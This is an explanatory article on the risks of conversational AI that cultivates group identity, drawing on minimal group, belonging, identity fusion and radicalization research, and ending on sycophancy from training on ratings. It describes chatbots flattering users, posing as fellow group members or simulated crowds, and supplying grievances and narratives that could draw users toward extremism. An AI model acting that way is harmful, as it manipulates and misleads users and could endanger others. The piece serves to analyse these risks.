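# Risks of AI Systems That Cultivate Group Identity and Belonging in Users

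## Group identity, belonging and conversational AI

Conversational AI systems are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Most people use them for practical tasks, but these systems can also say "we" and speak as a fellow Christian or a fellow socialist, keep a lonely person company, become the focus of a community, or pose as several hundred people who agree with one another. Each of these uses draws on people's wish to belong, which whoever runs the system could use to change what people believe, keep them using a product, or move them to political action. Psychologists were studying this wish long before chatbots existed. Their experiments have found that people can come to feel part of a group on very slight grounds, and their health research has found that belonging can do people a great deal of good.

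### Social identity

Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to groups. The definition goes back to *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979), a founding statement of social identity theory. The group a person counts as "us" is the ingroup, and any group counted as "them" is an outgroup. For Tajfel and Turner, people form a group if they see themselves as belonging to the same category, care about that to some degree, and roughly agree on what the group is worth. Members don't have to meet, so a nation and the supporters of a football club both count as groups.

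According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and their self-image depends partly on the groups they belong to. They therefore want those groups to look good, which is possible only in comparison with other groups. So they tend to look for differences that favor their own group, or to create them. The result is ingroup bias, which means treating or judging members of one's own group better than others.

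Tajfel and Turner set three conditions for this. The person must see the membership as part of who they are, and being labelled a member by someone else is not enough. There must also be something on which to compare the groups, and the outgroup must seem worth comparing with. A chatbot that tells a user "you're one of us" has only applied a label, which does not meet these conditions by itself.

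They also placed social behavior on a scale. Near one end, people deal with each other as individuals, as old friends do, and near the other they deal with each other purely as members of groups, like soldiers of opposing armies in a battle. Ingroup bias belongs to the group end. A chatbot that acts as a friend deals with the user mostly as an individual, so research on the need to belong fits it better than research on ingroup bias.

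### The minimal group experiments

In the 1960s, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they wanted the same scarce things. Muzafer Sherif had shown this in boys' summer camps, where friendships from the first days broke down once the organizers put the friends in competing teams. Henri Tajfel wanted to see how people would treat members of other groups without such competition. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) describes a setting designed so that neither self-interest nor existing hostility could explain why one person would favor another.

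The best-known version used 48 boys aged 14 and 15 from a state school in Bristol, according to Neeson in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*. The boys looked at paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and said which they preferred. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, supposedly based on his preference. They had assigned the groups at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*, and no boy knew who else was in his group.

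Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of tables. Each table listed pairs of point awards for two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group, and he had to choose one pair. The points were worth real money, and he could never award any to himself.

The tables let the experimenters tell apart four things a boy might be aiming at, which *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* defines as follows:

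- parity: the same amount for both boys
- maximum joint profit: the largest total for the two together
- maximum ingroup profit: the largest amount for the ingroup boy, whatever the other gets
- maximum difference: the largest lead for the ingroup boy, even if he ends up with less

A psychology textbook from Lumen Learning gives the example of a boy who might award 8 points to an ingroup member and 3 to an outgroup member, although the same table let him give 13 to each. He would choose 8–3 only if he cared about the ingroup member's lead, because 13–13 is equal, more than doubles the total and gives the ingroup member five more points.

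Tajfel and Turner report that maximizing the ingroup's lead over the outgroup influenced participants' choices more than maximizing the ingroup's profit, although fairness was influential too. When both recipients came from the same group, the boys split the points roughly evenly. But pairs of outgroup members received less in total than pairs of ingroup members, even though giving them more would have taken nothing from the ingroup.

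Psychologists have argued about the explanation ever since. Some suspect that participants did what they guessed the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports collected after the sessions, very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it, but the complaint persists. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that the design removes everything people normally use to decide how to divide things, such as merit, need and past dealings, and that what is left is then presented as a general truth about human beings. That seems a fair warning against overreading the results, though it doesn't explain why participants favored their own group in particular.

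A more damaging challenge is that people may favor their ingroup because they expect its members to favor them back. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* reviews experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues in which participants showed favoritism when they also received allocations from others, but not when the experimenters paid them a fixed sum.

The newest challenge to group-based explanations of favouritism is that groups may not be necessary. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) describes seven experiments by Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey with more than 1,400 people in Britain. Participants chose between paintings, estimated numbers of dots or tossed a coin, and then assigned money to one other person, knowing only that person's result on the same task. Although nobody mentioned groups, participants gave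 43.1% more, on average, to someone whose result matched their own, coin tosses included. In *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey cautions that he and Deschrijver are not claiming that group identity is unimportant. The experiments did not test machines, but if the finding carries over to them, a chatbot might earn some goodwill just by expressing a preference for the same painter as the user.

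### How large ingroup favoritism is

Favoritism toward one's own group is weaker in pooled studies than textbook accounts of the Klee and Kandinsky boys can suggest. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined studies in which people could give up something of their own to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with ingroup members, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32).

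If cooperation follows a bell curve, a person dealing with an ingroup member will be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outgroup member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two distributions overlap by nearly 90%. The effect is too small to predict what a particular person will do, but a campaign that reaches millions of people doesn't need to predict individual behavior.

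The average combines two different results that bear on Yamagishi's argument. The effect was 0.42 when the players' outcomes depended on each other, but 0.19 when they didn't, as when one player simply decides how much to give another. So the expectation of a returned favor seems to explain much of ingroup favoritism, while the group label alone explains a small part. Balliet and colleagues also found that the favoritism came from extra generosity toward the ingroup, not hostility toward the outgroup. This is reassuring up to a point, since warmth toward one's own group does not lead to hatred of other groups unless something more is added.

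The conditions that increase group bias are fairly well known. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a review of four decades of minimal group studies, which found that bias grew when experimenters presented membership as chosen, told members that they shared a common fate, stressed loyalty or competition, or portrayed the outgroup as immoral. Appeals to equality reduced it. All of these things can be done with words, so a chatbot could do them too.

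Most participants in this research have been white, middle-class students in rich countries. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) tested a broader sample of 1,850 people and found that favoritism varied substantially between countries and was higher where society was less certain. An average from American or Dutch laboratories may be a poor guide to how people in Lebanon or Brazil would respond to the same appeal to group identity.

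### The need to belong

Ingroup bias explains whom people favor better than it explains why they return to the same group, or the same chatbot, every evening. *The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) argues that people have a basic drive, almost as compelling as the need for food, to form and keep a minimum number of lasting relationships. Satisfying this drive requires frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within stable bonds in which each person cares about the other's welfare. Friendly encounters with a series of strangers are not enough, nor is a close friendship without regular contact.

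The theory also holds that the need to belong can be satisfied, so people who have enough bonds look less hard for new ones. One bond can also replace another over time. Baumeister and Leary gave the example of a hypothetical young man who has no family or close relationships but is content because he has devoted himself to a radical political movement. The example shows why the theory interests people who study extremism.

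Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th anniversary of Baumeister & Leary's seminal paper*, describes how later research broadened its focus from close relationships to social connections of all kinds. These include "social surrogates", which are stand-ins for human company such as a favorite television character. People who used them also tended to report better well-being. An AI character that can reply to the user could plausibly serve as a social surrogate too.

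### Belonging and health

Belonging to a group can also be good for people. *Social identification-building interventions to improve health*, by Steffens, LaRue and colleagues, pooled 27 studies, with 2,230 participants, of programs that try to strengthen people's identification with a group. The programs improved health by 0.66 standard deviations on average, with a plausible range of 0.34 to 0.97. The average is about twice the size of the favoritism effect. Programs in which members made decisions together had the largest effect (1.26), while sessions of shared reminiscence had no measurable effect (−0.05). The programs also tended to work better where participants had come to identify with the group, which suggests that identification accounted for some of the improvement.

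Surveys point the same way, but less firmly. *Depressed?*, in Scientific American, argues that a sense of connection to a group protects mental health, and that contact with individuals alone does not. *Social identification and depression* (Postmes, Wichmann and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 76 studies covering 31,016 people and found that those who identified more strongly with a group reported less depression, but the correlation was only −.15, or about 2% of the variation between people. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong protective link to a mild harmful one. The link presumably depends a lot on the group.

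Belonging to different types of group also seems to help. *Diversity of Group Memberships Predicts Well-Being* (Charles, Stevenson and colleagues, 2023) used data on 5,838 people from a long-running English study of aging. Those who belonged to more types of group, such as a church and a sports club instead of two sports clubs, had better well-being four years later, even after accounting for their initial well-being and loneliness. Charles and colleagues add that groups can also harm their members by denying them support or conflicting with their other loyalties. A new attachment, including one to a chatbot, is therefore probably good if it adds to a person's existing groups and more suspect if it crowds them out.

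### The AI systems

The debate covers three kinds of AI system, which differ mainly in their intended purpose. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do many tasks, from writing code to giving advice about a divorce. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Nomi, are sold as friends, partners or characters. Bots built for a cause speak for a party, a church, a campaign or a movement.

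All three usually run on a language model. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, from which it learns the vocabulary and grievances of almost every group that writes. The developer then trains it on example answers and on ratings of its replies. This makes the model more useful but can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Whoever deploys the model can also add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A campaign can therefore make a general-purpose model partisan by writing a page of instructions.

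### Four routes to group identity

A system can cultivate group identity most directly by speaking as a fellow member of the user's group. Political campaigns, advertisers and foreign governments might want this to persuade people, on the theory that people listen more readily to their own side. A movement could use the same voice to mobilize people who already agree with it to vote, donate, protest or recruit. A general-purpose chatbot could also start to write "we" without anyone planning it, by picking up a user's way of talking. The minimal group research offers only loose support here, because it measured how people divide money among other people, not whether they believe what a machine tells them.

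A companion, by contrast, offers a bond between two parties, close to the "old friends" end of Tajfel and Turner's scale. The company that sells it has an interest in continued use, since a subscriber who feels attached keeps paying. Such a product can easily provide frequent, pleasant contact. Mutual care is harder to provide, and it is an open question whether a user's feeling of being cared for is enough to satisfy the need to belong. A companion that substitutes for human contact might help a lonely person, or it might ease the loneliness that would otherwise have led them to meet people.

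When users find each other and an AI system becomes the center of a community, there is now a real human group, with its own jargon and perhaps its own outgroup, such as skeptics or the company that keeps altering the model. A company might welcome such a community because members keep one another using the product and bring in new customers. The leader of a movement might want one to mobilize people, and a community can also form without anyone intending it. Baumeister and Leary's young man would fit in well. For a few members, the attachment might deepen into identity fusion, a felt oneness with the group. Researchers have studied identity fusion as one factor in radicalization, the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause.

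The remaining route, a simulated crowd, requires no relationship with the user. One operator runs many AI accounts that pose as separate people and appear to agree. Governments, campaigns and marketers might want a simulated crowd to persuade people, by making a fringe opinion look like what "people like us" think, or to mobilize them, by giving the impression that everyone else is already going to the march. The idea has a precedent in Solomon Asch's psychology experiments of the early 1950s, in which many participants went along with a small group of strangers hired to give plainly wrong answers. Gabriel suggests that participants did so because they wanted the strangers to accept them.

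## Identity fusion and the paths into political violence

The boys in Tajfel's experiments lost nothing by favoring their own group. Ordinary ingroup bias doesn't explain why anyone would risk their freedom or their life to commit political violence. Psychologists William Swann in Texas and Ángel Gómez in Madrid began looking for an explanation in 2005, when the September 11 attacks and the Madrid train bombings were still recent. They proposed the concept of identity fusion, in which the personal self stays strong and merges with the group.

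Fusion is a fairly common feeling. Other researchers have focused on how someone goes from having feelings and opinions to carrying out an attack, and their work helps explain why so few people do.

### How fusion differs from identification

Tajfel and Turner's scale of social behavior implies that the more people who identify with a group act as its members, the less they act as individuals. Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024) reject this for strongly fused people in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*. They argue that such people act strongly as individuals and as group members at the same time, and put their personal drive into the group's aims.

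They cite experiments in which researchers asked people how they would react to a physical attack on themselves or on their group. Imagining either attack made strongly fused people more willing to fight and die for the group, but had no such effect on weakly fused people. In another experiment, hard exercise such as running sprints or playing dodgeball made strongly fused high school students more generous to a group member in need. Both results would be surprising if people lost their personal sense of self in the group.

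Fused people also care about the other members as individuals, and often describe them as relatives. One prisoner told Gómez's team, "Members of the gang are my family." The original statement of the theory, *When group membership gets personal*, distinguishes local fusion, with people one knows, from extended fusion, in which people project the same feeling onto a large group of strangers, such as a nation. A person who has met a movement only online would need extended fusion to feel this way about its members.

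### Measuring fusion

The original measure is a set of five pictures, each with one circle for the self and another for the group. The circles are apart in the first picture, and the self circle is completely inside the group circle in the last. Respondents choose the picture that best fits their relationship with the group, and researchers classify respondents as fused only if they choose the last one.

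Gómez et al. (2011), in *On the Nature of Identity Fusion*, added a verbal scale of seven statements, such as "I make my group strong." In that statement the respondent does something for the group, whereas items on scales of ordinary identification tend to be about what the group does to the respondent. *Identity Fusion* (2016) gives the example of an identification item about feeling embarrassed when the media criticize the group. More recently, Wright, An and Ahn (2025) have tried to estimate fusion from what people write.

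Roughly 40% of Spaniards and 20% of Americans in early samples were fused with their country, according to the picture measure. Twenty percent of American adults is about 50 million people, almost none of whom will ever hurt anyone for the United States outside military service. Fusion alone therefore can't be enough to produce violence.

### The self-sacrifice dilemmas

The best-known fusion experiments adapt the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Swann et al. (2010) changed it so that participants could sacrifice themselves. Spanish participants completed the picture measure and a scale of ordinary identification with Spain, then read one of four dilemmas online.

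| Participants | The sacrifice on offer | Fused people who chose it | Others who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Jump in front of the trolley to save five Spaniards | 75% | 24% |
| 207 | Jump to save five Europeans, when diverting the trolley would kill one Spaniard instead | 63% | 24% |
| 66 | Jump to save five Europeans, when five Americans are also about to die | 88% | 10% |
| 171 | Push another Spaniard aside and jump in his place, to kill terrorists fleeing the Madrid bombings | 63% | 4% |

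The last dilemma is the strangest and probably the most informative. The other Spaniard was about to jump anyway, so the terrorists would die whatever the participant did, and most fused participants still wanted to do it themselves. In the third dilemma nobody chose to die for the Americans, though fused participants were no more prejudiced against Americans than the rest. How strongly people identified with Spain made no difference in any of the four. (Swann, Klein and Gómez later cite this paper as evidence that fused Spaniards would die for Spain but not for Europe, which is hard to square with the second and third rows.)

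Swann et al. (2014) then ran seven more studies of what people experience as they decide. Strongly fused people reacted emotionally to the danger facing fellow members, which made them willing to sacrifice themselves. Weakly fused people's first impulse was to save their own lives. When the researchers pressed participants to answer immediately, fused people became even more willing to die for other Spaniards.

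Participants risked nothing by ticking a box that said they would jump off a bridge, and people who feel devoted to Spain may simply enjoy describing themselves as heroes. The samples were also small, with only 24 fused participants in the first study.

### Fighters in Libya

A survey of people who had risked their lives answers part of that objection. In 2011 Brian McQuinn, an Oxford researcher, joined an aid convoy to the Libyan city of Misrata, where civilians had taken up arms against Muammar Gaddafi. Harvey Whitehouse, an anthropologist at Oxford, joined him as the war was ending, and the two persuaded the revolution's leaders to let them survey 179 members of four battalions. Some had fought on the front line, and others had repaired vehicles or driven ambulances.

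The picture measure barely distinguished the fighters from one another because nearly all of them chose complete overlap. According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014), 99% of frontline fighters were fused with their families and 97% with their battalions. So the researchers also asked which bond was strongest. Among frontline fighters, 45% chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those in support roles.

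Combat may have created the bond, or the men who already felt closest to the battalion may have been the ones who volunteered for the front, as Whitehouse concedes in The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*. A survey taken once can't separate the two explanations. Only 1% of those surveyed were fused with ordinary Libyans who supported the revolution but hadn't joined a battalion. Wanting the same outcome was apparently not nearly enough to produce fusion, and fighters told the researchers that people who hadn't shared their experience couldn't understand it.

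### The pooled evidence

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with a total of 36,880 participants. Fusion had an average correlation of .50 with outcomes such as willingness to fight and die for the group, support for violent protest, and hostility toward an outgroup. That is very large by the standards of social psychology, and accounts for about a quarter of the variation between people. The correlation for ordinary identification was .37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

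The results varied widely between studies, though. More than 90% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, and the country, the type of group and the age of the participants explained little of it. Of the 106 results in the analysis, 64 came from Spain and 21 from the United States.

Fusion's advantage over identification is also less secure than the headline numbers suggest. It was clear in published studies but absent in unpublished ones, though it returned when Varmann and colleagues compared only studies that had measured both fusion and identification. The verbal fusion scale also did not significantly outperform the most widely used identification scale, which includes items such as whether criticism of the group feels like a personal insult. That scale may measure fusion under another name, or fusion may just be strong identification measured with stronger wording.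 Swann and colleagues reply that fusion is no more strong identification than galloping is fast walking, since a horse uses different muscle fibers to gallop. The analogy is good, but the pooled results don't show whether it holds for fusion.

Varmann and colleagues, several of whom helped develop fusion theory, acknowledge weaknesses in its evidence. Most of the studies in their meta-analysis measured fusion and extremism at the same time, so a third factor could be causing both. Most also recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. For these reasons, the researchers think the average association is "likely inflated."

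Some of the evidence is stronger. Swann and colleagues describe experiments in which raising people's fusion with a group also raised their stated willingness to fight for it, so the link is not purely correlational. Studies of imprisoned jihadists have found higher fusion among them than among Muslims imprisoned for other crimes, which is at least evidence about people who acted, not just about stated willingness. In the clearest example of fusion predicting a later action, people who had felt strongly fused with Cecil, a well-known lion killed by an American trophy hunter, were more likely to have donated to a conservation group nine months later.

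### What causes fusion

Whitehouse attributes identity fusion to shared suffering. People keep going over painful events and come to see them as part of who they are. If others went through the same thing, the group becomes part of the self too. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* reports three tests of this explanation. Among Republicans and Unionists in Northern Ireland, those who reported more shared suffering were more fused with their group, and how much they had reflected on it accounted for the link. The same pattern held among Bostonians after the 2013 marathon bombing. In the third study, an experiment, reminding Bostonians of the bombing increased fusion among those who had experienced it as negative.

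The effect may be temporary, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* indicates. Swann and colleagues add that suffering together could also drive people apart, for instance if earthquake survivors had looted one another's homes.

Fusion can also come from a belief that members share some essence, whether genes or deeply held values. Identical twins are more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and more willing to make sacrifices for each other. Among people who were already strongly fused with a group, prompts to think about shared values strengthened their sense of family as much as prompts about shared biology did. This matters for movements whose members aren't related, because they can easily appeal to shared values instead of ancestry.

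Feeling understood by a group is a third cause of fusion, and it requires neither hardship nor kinship. *Feeling Understood Fosters Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Vázquez et al., 2024) reports eight studies, including interviews with gang members in Spanish prisons. In the two experiments, people who came to feel that the group saw them as they saw themselves became more fused with it, which made them more willing to fight and die for it. People with a low opinion of themselves also feel understood by those who share that opinion. Earlier research on incels, men who resent women for rejecting them, found that those who felt understood by other incels were more fused with the incel community, and that the more fused men were more likely to harass women online.

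People can fuse with targets other than groups. Swann and colleagues review studies of people fused with a romantic partner, a brand, a value such as freedom, or a political leader. In one set of studies, most of Donald Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to the Republican Party. Swann and colleagues suggest that people fuse more readily with a target that is clearly defined, behaves consistently and fits what they already care about.

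Fusion is durable but not permanent. The researchers who proposed the concept once called fusion irrevocable. They have since withdrawn that claim, partly because Spaniards' fusion with Spain fell after a royal corruption scandal and after a Spanish region twice tried to secede. Their willingness to fight for the country did not fall. Terrorists who leave their groups often report that leaders betrayed or mistreated them, while outsiders' arguments against the group's legitimacy have sometimes increased support for it among those most at risk.

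### Fusion and threat

Most people are fused with their families and live peacefully next to other families. Fusion theorists therefore argue that fusion leads to violence mainly when members believe the group is in danger. The evidence fits reasonably well. Israeli Jews who were strongly fused became more supportive of hostility toward Palestinians when Palestinian attacks increased. Football supporters fused with their club are more violent toward rival fans, but not toward other people. Vazquez et al. (2023) go further and propose that fused people are ordinarily positive toward outgroups they know well, and turn hostile only under threat. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* similarly argues that fusion is a source of confidence in dealing with others.

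Some of this is close to true by definition, because the questions in the usual questionnaire already involve a threat to the group. For example, it asks whether hurting people is acceptable if it protects the group.

Fusion and threat together do not seem to be enough to produce violence. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* describes an analysis of texts by terrorists and other violent extremists, which suggests that hostility toward an outgroup and a group norm permitting violence also play a part. A fused Quaker who felt threatened, for example, would presumably respond without violence. In a survey of a Moroccan community with links to militant jihad (Atran, Sheikh and Gomez, 2014), only people who were fused with a family-like group and also held Sharia law sacred were, on average, more willing than unwilling to make costly sacrifices.

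### Needs, narratives and networks

Fusion research studies people who already belong to a group. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, tries to explain how someone finds a violent one. *The Three Pillars of Radicalization* (2019), which he wrote with Jocelyn Bélanger and Rohan Gunaratna, sets out his "three N" model of needs, narratives and networks.

The need is for significance, the wish to matter and be respected. Humiliation, failure, an insult to one's group or the chance to become a hero can arouse it. Everyone has this need, and people usually satisfy it harmlessly, for example by raising children or getting promoted. A narrative directs it toward violence by naming a culprit and presenting an attack on that culprit as an honorable way to matter. The network is the people who vouch for the narrative and admire those who act on it. Without them, most people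 would find the narrative implausible or its demands repellent.

Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested parts of the model in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), using records of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders were more likely to have used violence if they had suffered economic or social setbacks or had radicalized friends. Having radicalized relatives made no such difference. Because everyone in the data had already broken the law for a cause, the study can help explain why some extremists turn violent, but not why some people who suffer setbacks become extremists and others don't.

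### Ostracism and openness to extreme groups

Laboratory studies of exclusion come closer to showing cause and effect. Most use Cyberball, an online game of catch in which the other players are really a computer program. After a few throws, they stop passing the ball to the participant. Even this minor exclusion reliably makes people feel worse.

Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams, in *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism* (2018), found that people were more open to extreme groups after being ostracized than after being included. Emma Renström, Hanna Bäck and Holly Knapton found in *Exploring a Pathway to Radicalization* (2020) that exclusion made people adapt to a radical group that welcomed them, but mainly if they were unusually sensitive to rejection. Clara Pretus and colleagues (2018) studied 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona who had already expressed support for jihadist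 violence. When Spanish players left them out of a game, the men became more willing to fight and die for causes they had not previously held sacred.

Exclusion can also bind people more tightly to a group they already belong to. In studies that Swann and colleagues review, ostracism led strongly fused people to endorse more extreme action for their group and to give it more money.

These experiments measure interest and stated willingness within minutes of a mild snub. They support the idea that rejected people are easier to recruit, as recruiters seem to have recognized, but they don't show that brief exclusion turns anyone into a terrorist. Lisa Zadro, Williams and Rick Richardson reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2004) that exclusion in Cyberball lowered people's sense of belonging even when they knew that a computer controlled the other players. This suggests that a program might also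 make people feel included, though it doesn't show that one can.

### Opinion and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study terrorism, describe radicalization as two separate pyramids in their article *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017). They object to any picture of it as a staircase from mild views to murder.

The opinion pyramid has people with no interest in the cause at its base. Above them are those who sympathize with it, then those who think violence for it is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at its base, then legal activists, then people who break the law for the cause, and terrorists at the top. People can skip levels in both pyramids, and a high position in one does not imply a high position in the other.

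McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people also join a violent group without first sharing its ideology. They join because a friend or brother is in it, or for revenge, status or excitement, and adopt the ideology later, if at all. A program that changed people's beliefs could therefore leave the number of attacks the same, while a program that changed whom they spent time with might change it.

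*Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (Wolfowicz et al., 2021), the largest review of risk factors, also separates attitudes, intentions and behavior. It combined 127 studies covering more than 100 factors. Demographic characteristics, which researchers had examined most often, had the smallest effects. Experiences and attitudes, such as discrimination or a sense of grievance, had larger effects. Psychological factors and factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control and friends who break the law, had the largest. Varmann and colleagues note that fusion was the strongest predictor of radical intentions. This ranking covers what people say they intend, and the review had far fewer studies of what people did.

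No factor on such a list could pick out future attackers, because the base rate, meaning the share of the whole population that commits political violence, is so low. Suppose that one person in 100,000 commits political violence, and that some trait makes a person ten times as likely to do so. That would be a very strong risk factor, but 9,999 out of every 10,000 people with the trait would still not commit it.

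Most people who say they would fight for a group never do, mostly for ordinary reasons. An attack requires skills, equipment and an opportunity, and it usually ends in prison or death. People have jobs, and parents who would be horrified. Most have strong inhibitions against hurting anyone, and a legal outlet like a march or an election is nearly always available. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* found that more than 70% of the British campaigners it surveyed were fused with their group, and that the fused campaigners expressed more willingness to fight and die for it than the others did. But that willingness was hypothetical, and they expressed it at a legal demonstration.

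### What a chatbot would have to supply

The research gives a fairly specific list of what a chatbot would need to lead a user into violence, whether someone wanted to use it that way or it drifted into doing so.

To draw a user toward political violence, a chatbot would need a grievance to build on. Millions of users already have one, such as being fired or humiliated in front of their friends. A chatbot can't inflict these injuries, but it can interpret them, for example by agreeing that a user's boss was corrupt and adding that bosses like that always target people like the user. Sycophancy would make this more likely, even if the developer had no bad intent.

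The narrative is the easiest part for a language model to supply, since it can fit almost any movement's story to a user's life in seconds. The recruits Kruglanski described had only pamphlets or sermons written for everyone. But extremist narratives were never scarce, so a tailored one may add less than it seems to.

People who live far from any fighting also learn about threats to their group largely through words. A chatbot could tell a user that their people face extermination and keep supplying new examples. But the user would still see the news and their own neighborhood, where nothing of the kind may be happening. The threat also has to be to a group the user is already fused with, and a system prompt can't create that attachment on the first evening of use.

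The network is harder for a chatbot to supply. A single chatbot can offer approval at any hour, and perhaps that is enough for a person whom everyone else ignores. Courts have already dealt with an attacker who had confided his plan to one. But the friends in Jasko's data could also come along, provide a weapon, or think less of someone who backed out, which a chatbot can't do. A system might make up for this by introducing the user to real extremists or by imitating a group of them, and either would worry a security service more than a private conversation does.

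The fusion research gives the most cause for concern about the feeling of being understood. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation can describe a user much as he sees himself. Flattery may be the wrong technique, since a man who despises himself wants someone who sees what he sees. In Gómez's experiments, however, the understanding came from the group. If it comes from a chatbot, the user might fuse with the movement the chatbot represents, with the chatbot itself, or with neither, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

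A chatbot most obviously lacks shared suffering. It has not lived through the shelling of Misrata or a bombing at a marathon finish line. It could lie about that, and some users might believe it, but the Libyan fighters were unwilling to extend the bond even to compatriots who had sat out the war. A chatbot could still help with the reflection that seems to turn pain into fusion, by asking a veteran or a refugee to go over what happened and who else was there, but the user would then bond with those other people. Users of the same product can also go through a loss together, for example when a company withdraws a companion that thousands of them loved, and they would then be likely to fuse with each other.

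## How a chatbot comes to speak as one of the user's group

A chatbot doesn't belong to any nation, church or party, so when it writes "we" about the user's people, it is using language it learned from human writers. Training that rewards agreement makes such language more likely. The chatbot may also have worked out who the user is, or its operator (the company, campaign or person that deploys it) may have told it whose side to take.

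### Group bias in the training text

People who write online mostly speak well of "us" and less well of "them", and language models learn from their writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested how much models reproduce this pattern. They had 77 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", at least 1,000 of each per model, and used a separate program to label every sentence positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models tested with those words alone, 52 were more positive after "We are" and 50 were more negative after "They are".

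In the pooled regression results for these models, the odds of being positive were 93% higher for "We are" sentences than for "They are" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 115% higher for "They are" sentences. The paper words these results as "93% more likely" and "115% more likely", which is easy to misread as a comparison of probabilities. If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, odds 93% higher would mean that about 45% of its "We are" sentences were positive. If 20% of its "We are" sentences were negative, odds 115% higher would mean that about 35% of its "They are" sentences were negative. The same test on human-written web text gave 68% and 70%, and most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

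The sentences are milder than the term "social identity bias" suggests. For example, one model wrote that "we" were "a group of talented young people". Many "We are" sentences on the web presumably come from companies and clubs advertising themselves, so a model could score high on this test by imitating promotional text. The test also involved no user, so "we" did not refer to a user's group.

Partisan text had a much larger effect. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three older families of models, training them further on Twitter posts by American Republicans or Democrats. The models' scores rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. The smallest model wrote of "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts, and called its outgroup "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic ones.

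The researchers then repeated the training on filtered posts. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference, but removing all sentences of both kinds brought the bias back to about its original level or below. The choice of training text therefore strongly affects the bias, although anyone building a partisan bot would have no reason to remove these sentences.

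Models from 2025 still show the pattern, but less uniformly. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one model each from DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Meta. All five favored the ingroup, and all but DeepSeek's were hostile to the outgroup. One weakness is that GPT-4.1 scored the sentences, including its own. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese models in Mandarin and found effects in the same direction in nearly all of them. Many of the effects were small, though, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Their odds ratios were often between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, if 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, 34% of "We are" sentences would be. Differences in rudeness and disrespect were more persistent.

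None of these studies covers the leading chatbots of late 2026. Hu and colleagues found less bias in models trained as assistants than in models without that training, and Prama and colleagues cut the gap in sentiment by up to 69% with training designed to reduce it. Developers can therefore probably reduce the bias.

Removing the bias from a finished model looks harder. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) traced the bias in GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 to a small number of internal connections. Disrupting those connections lowered the bias more than disrupting random ones did, but it also made the models substantially worse at judging grammar, completing everyday scenarios and predicting ordinary text.

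### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy helps explain why a model that has learned every group's vocabulary would pick that of the person it is talking to.

The usual explanation starts with human ratings. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a reply, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score such replies higher.

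Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealized case, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that agreeing replies all score slightly higher than correcting ones. If this gap doubles the odds to 1 to 2, the model agrees 33% of the time. Training twice as strong would multiply the original odds by four and raise the rate to 50%. A model that almost never agreed before the training would hardly change, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

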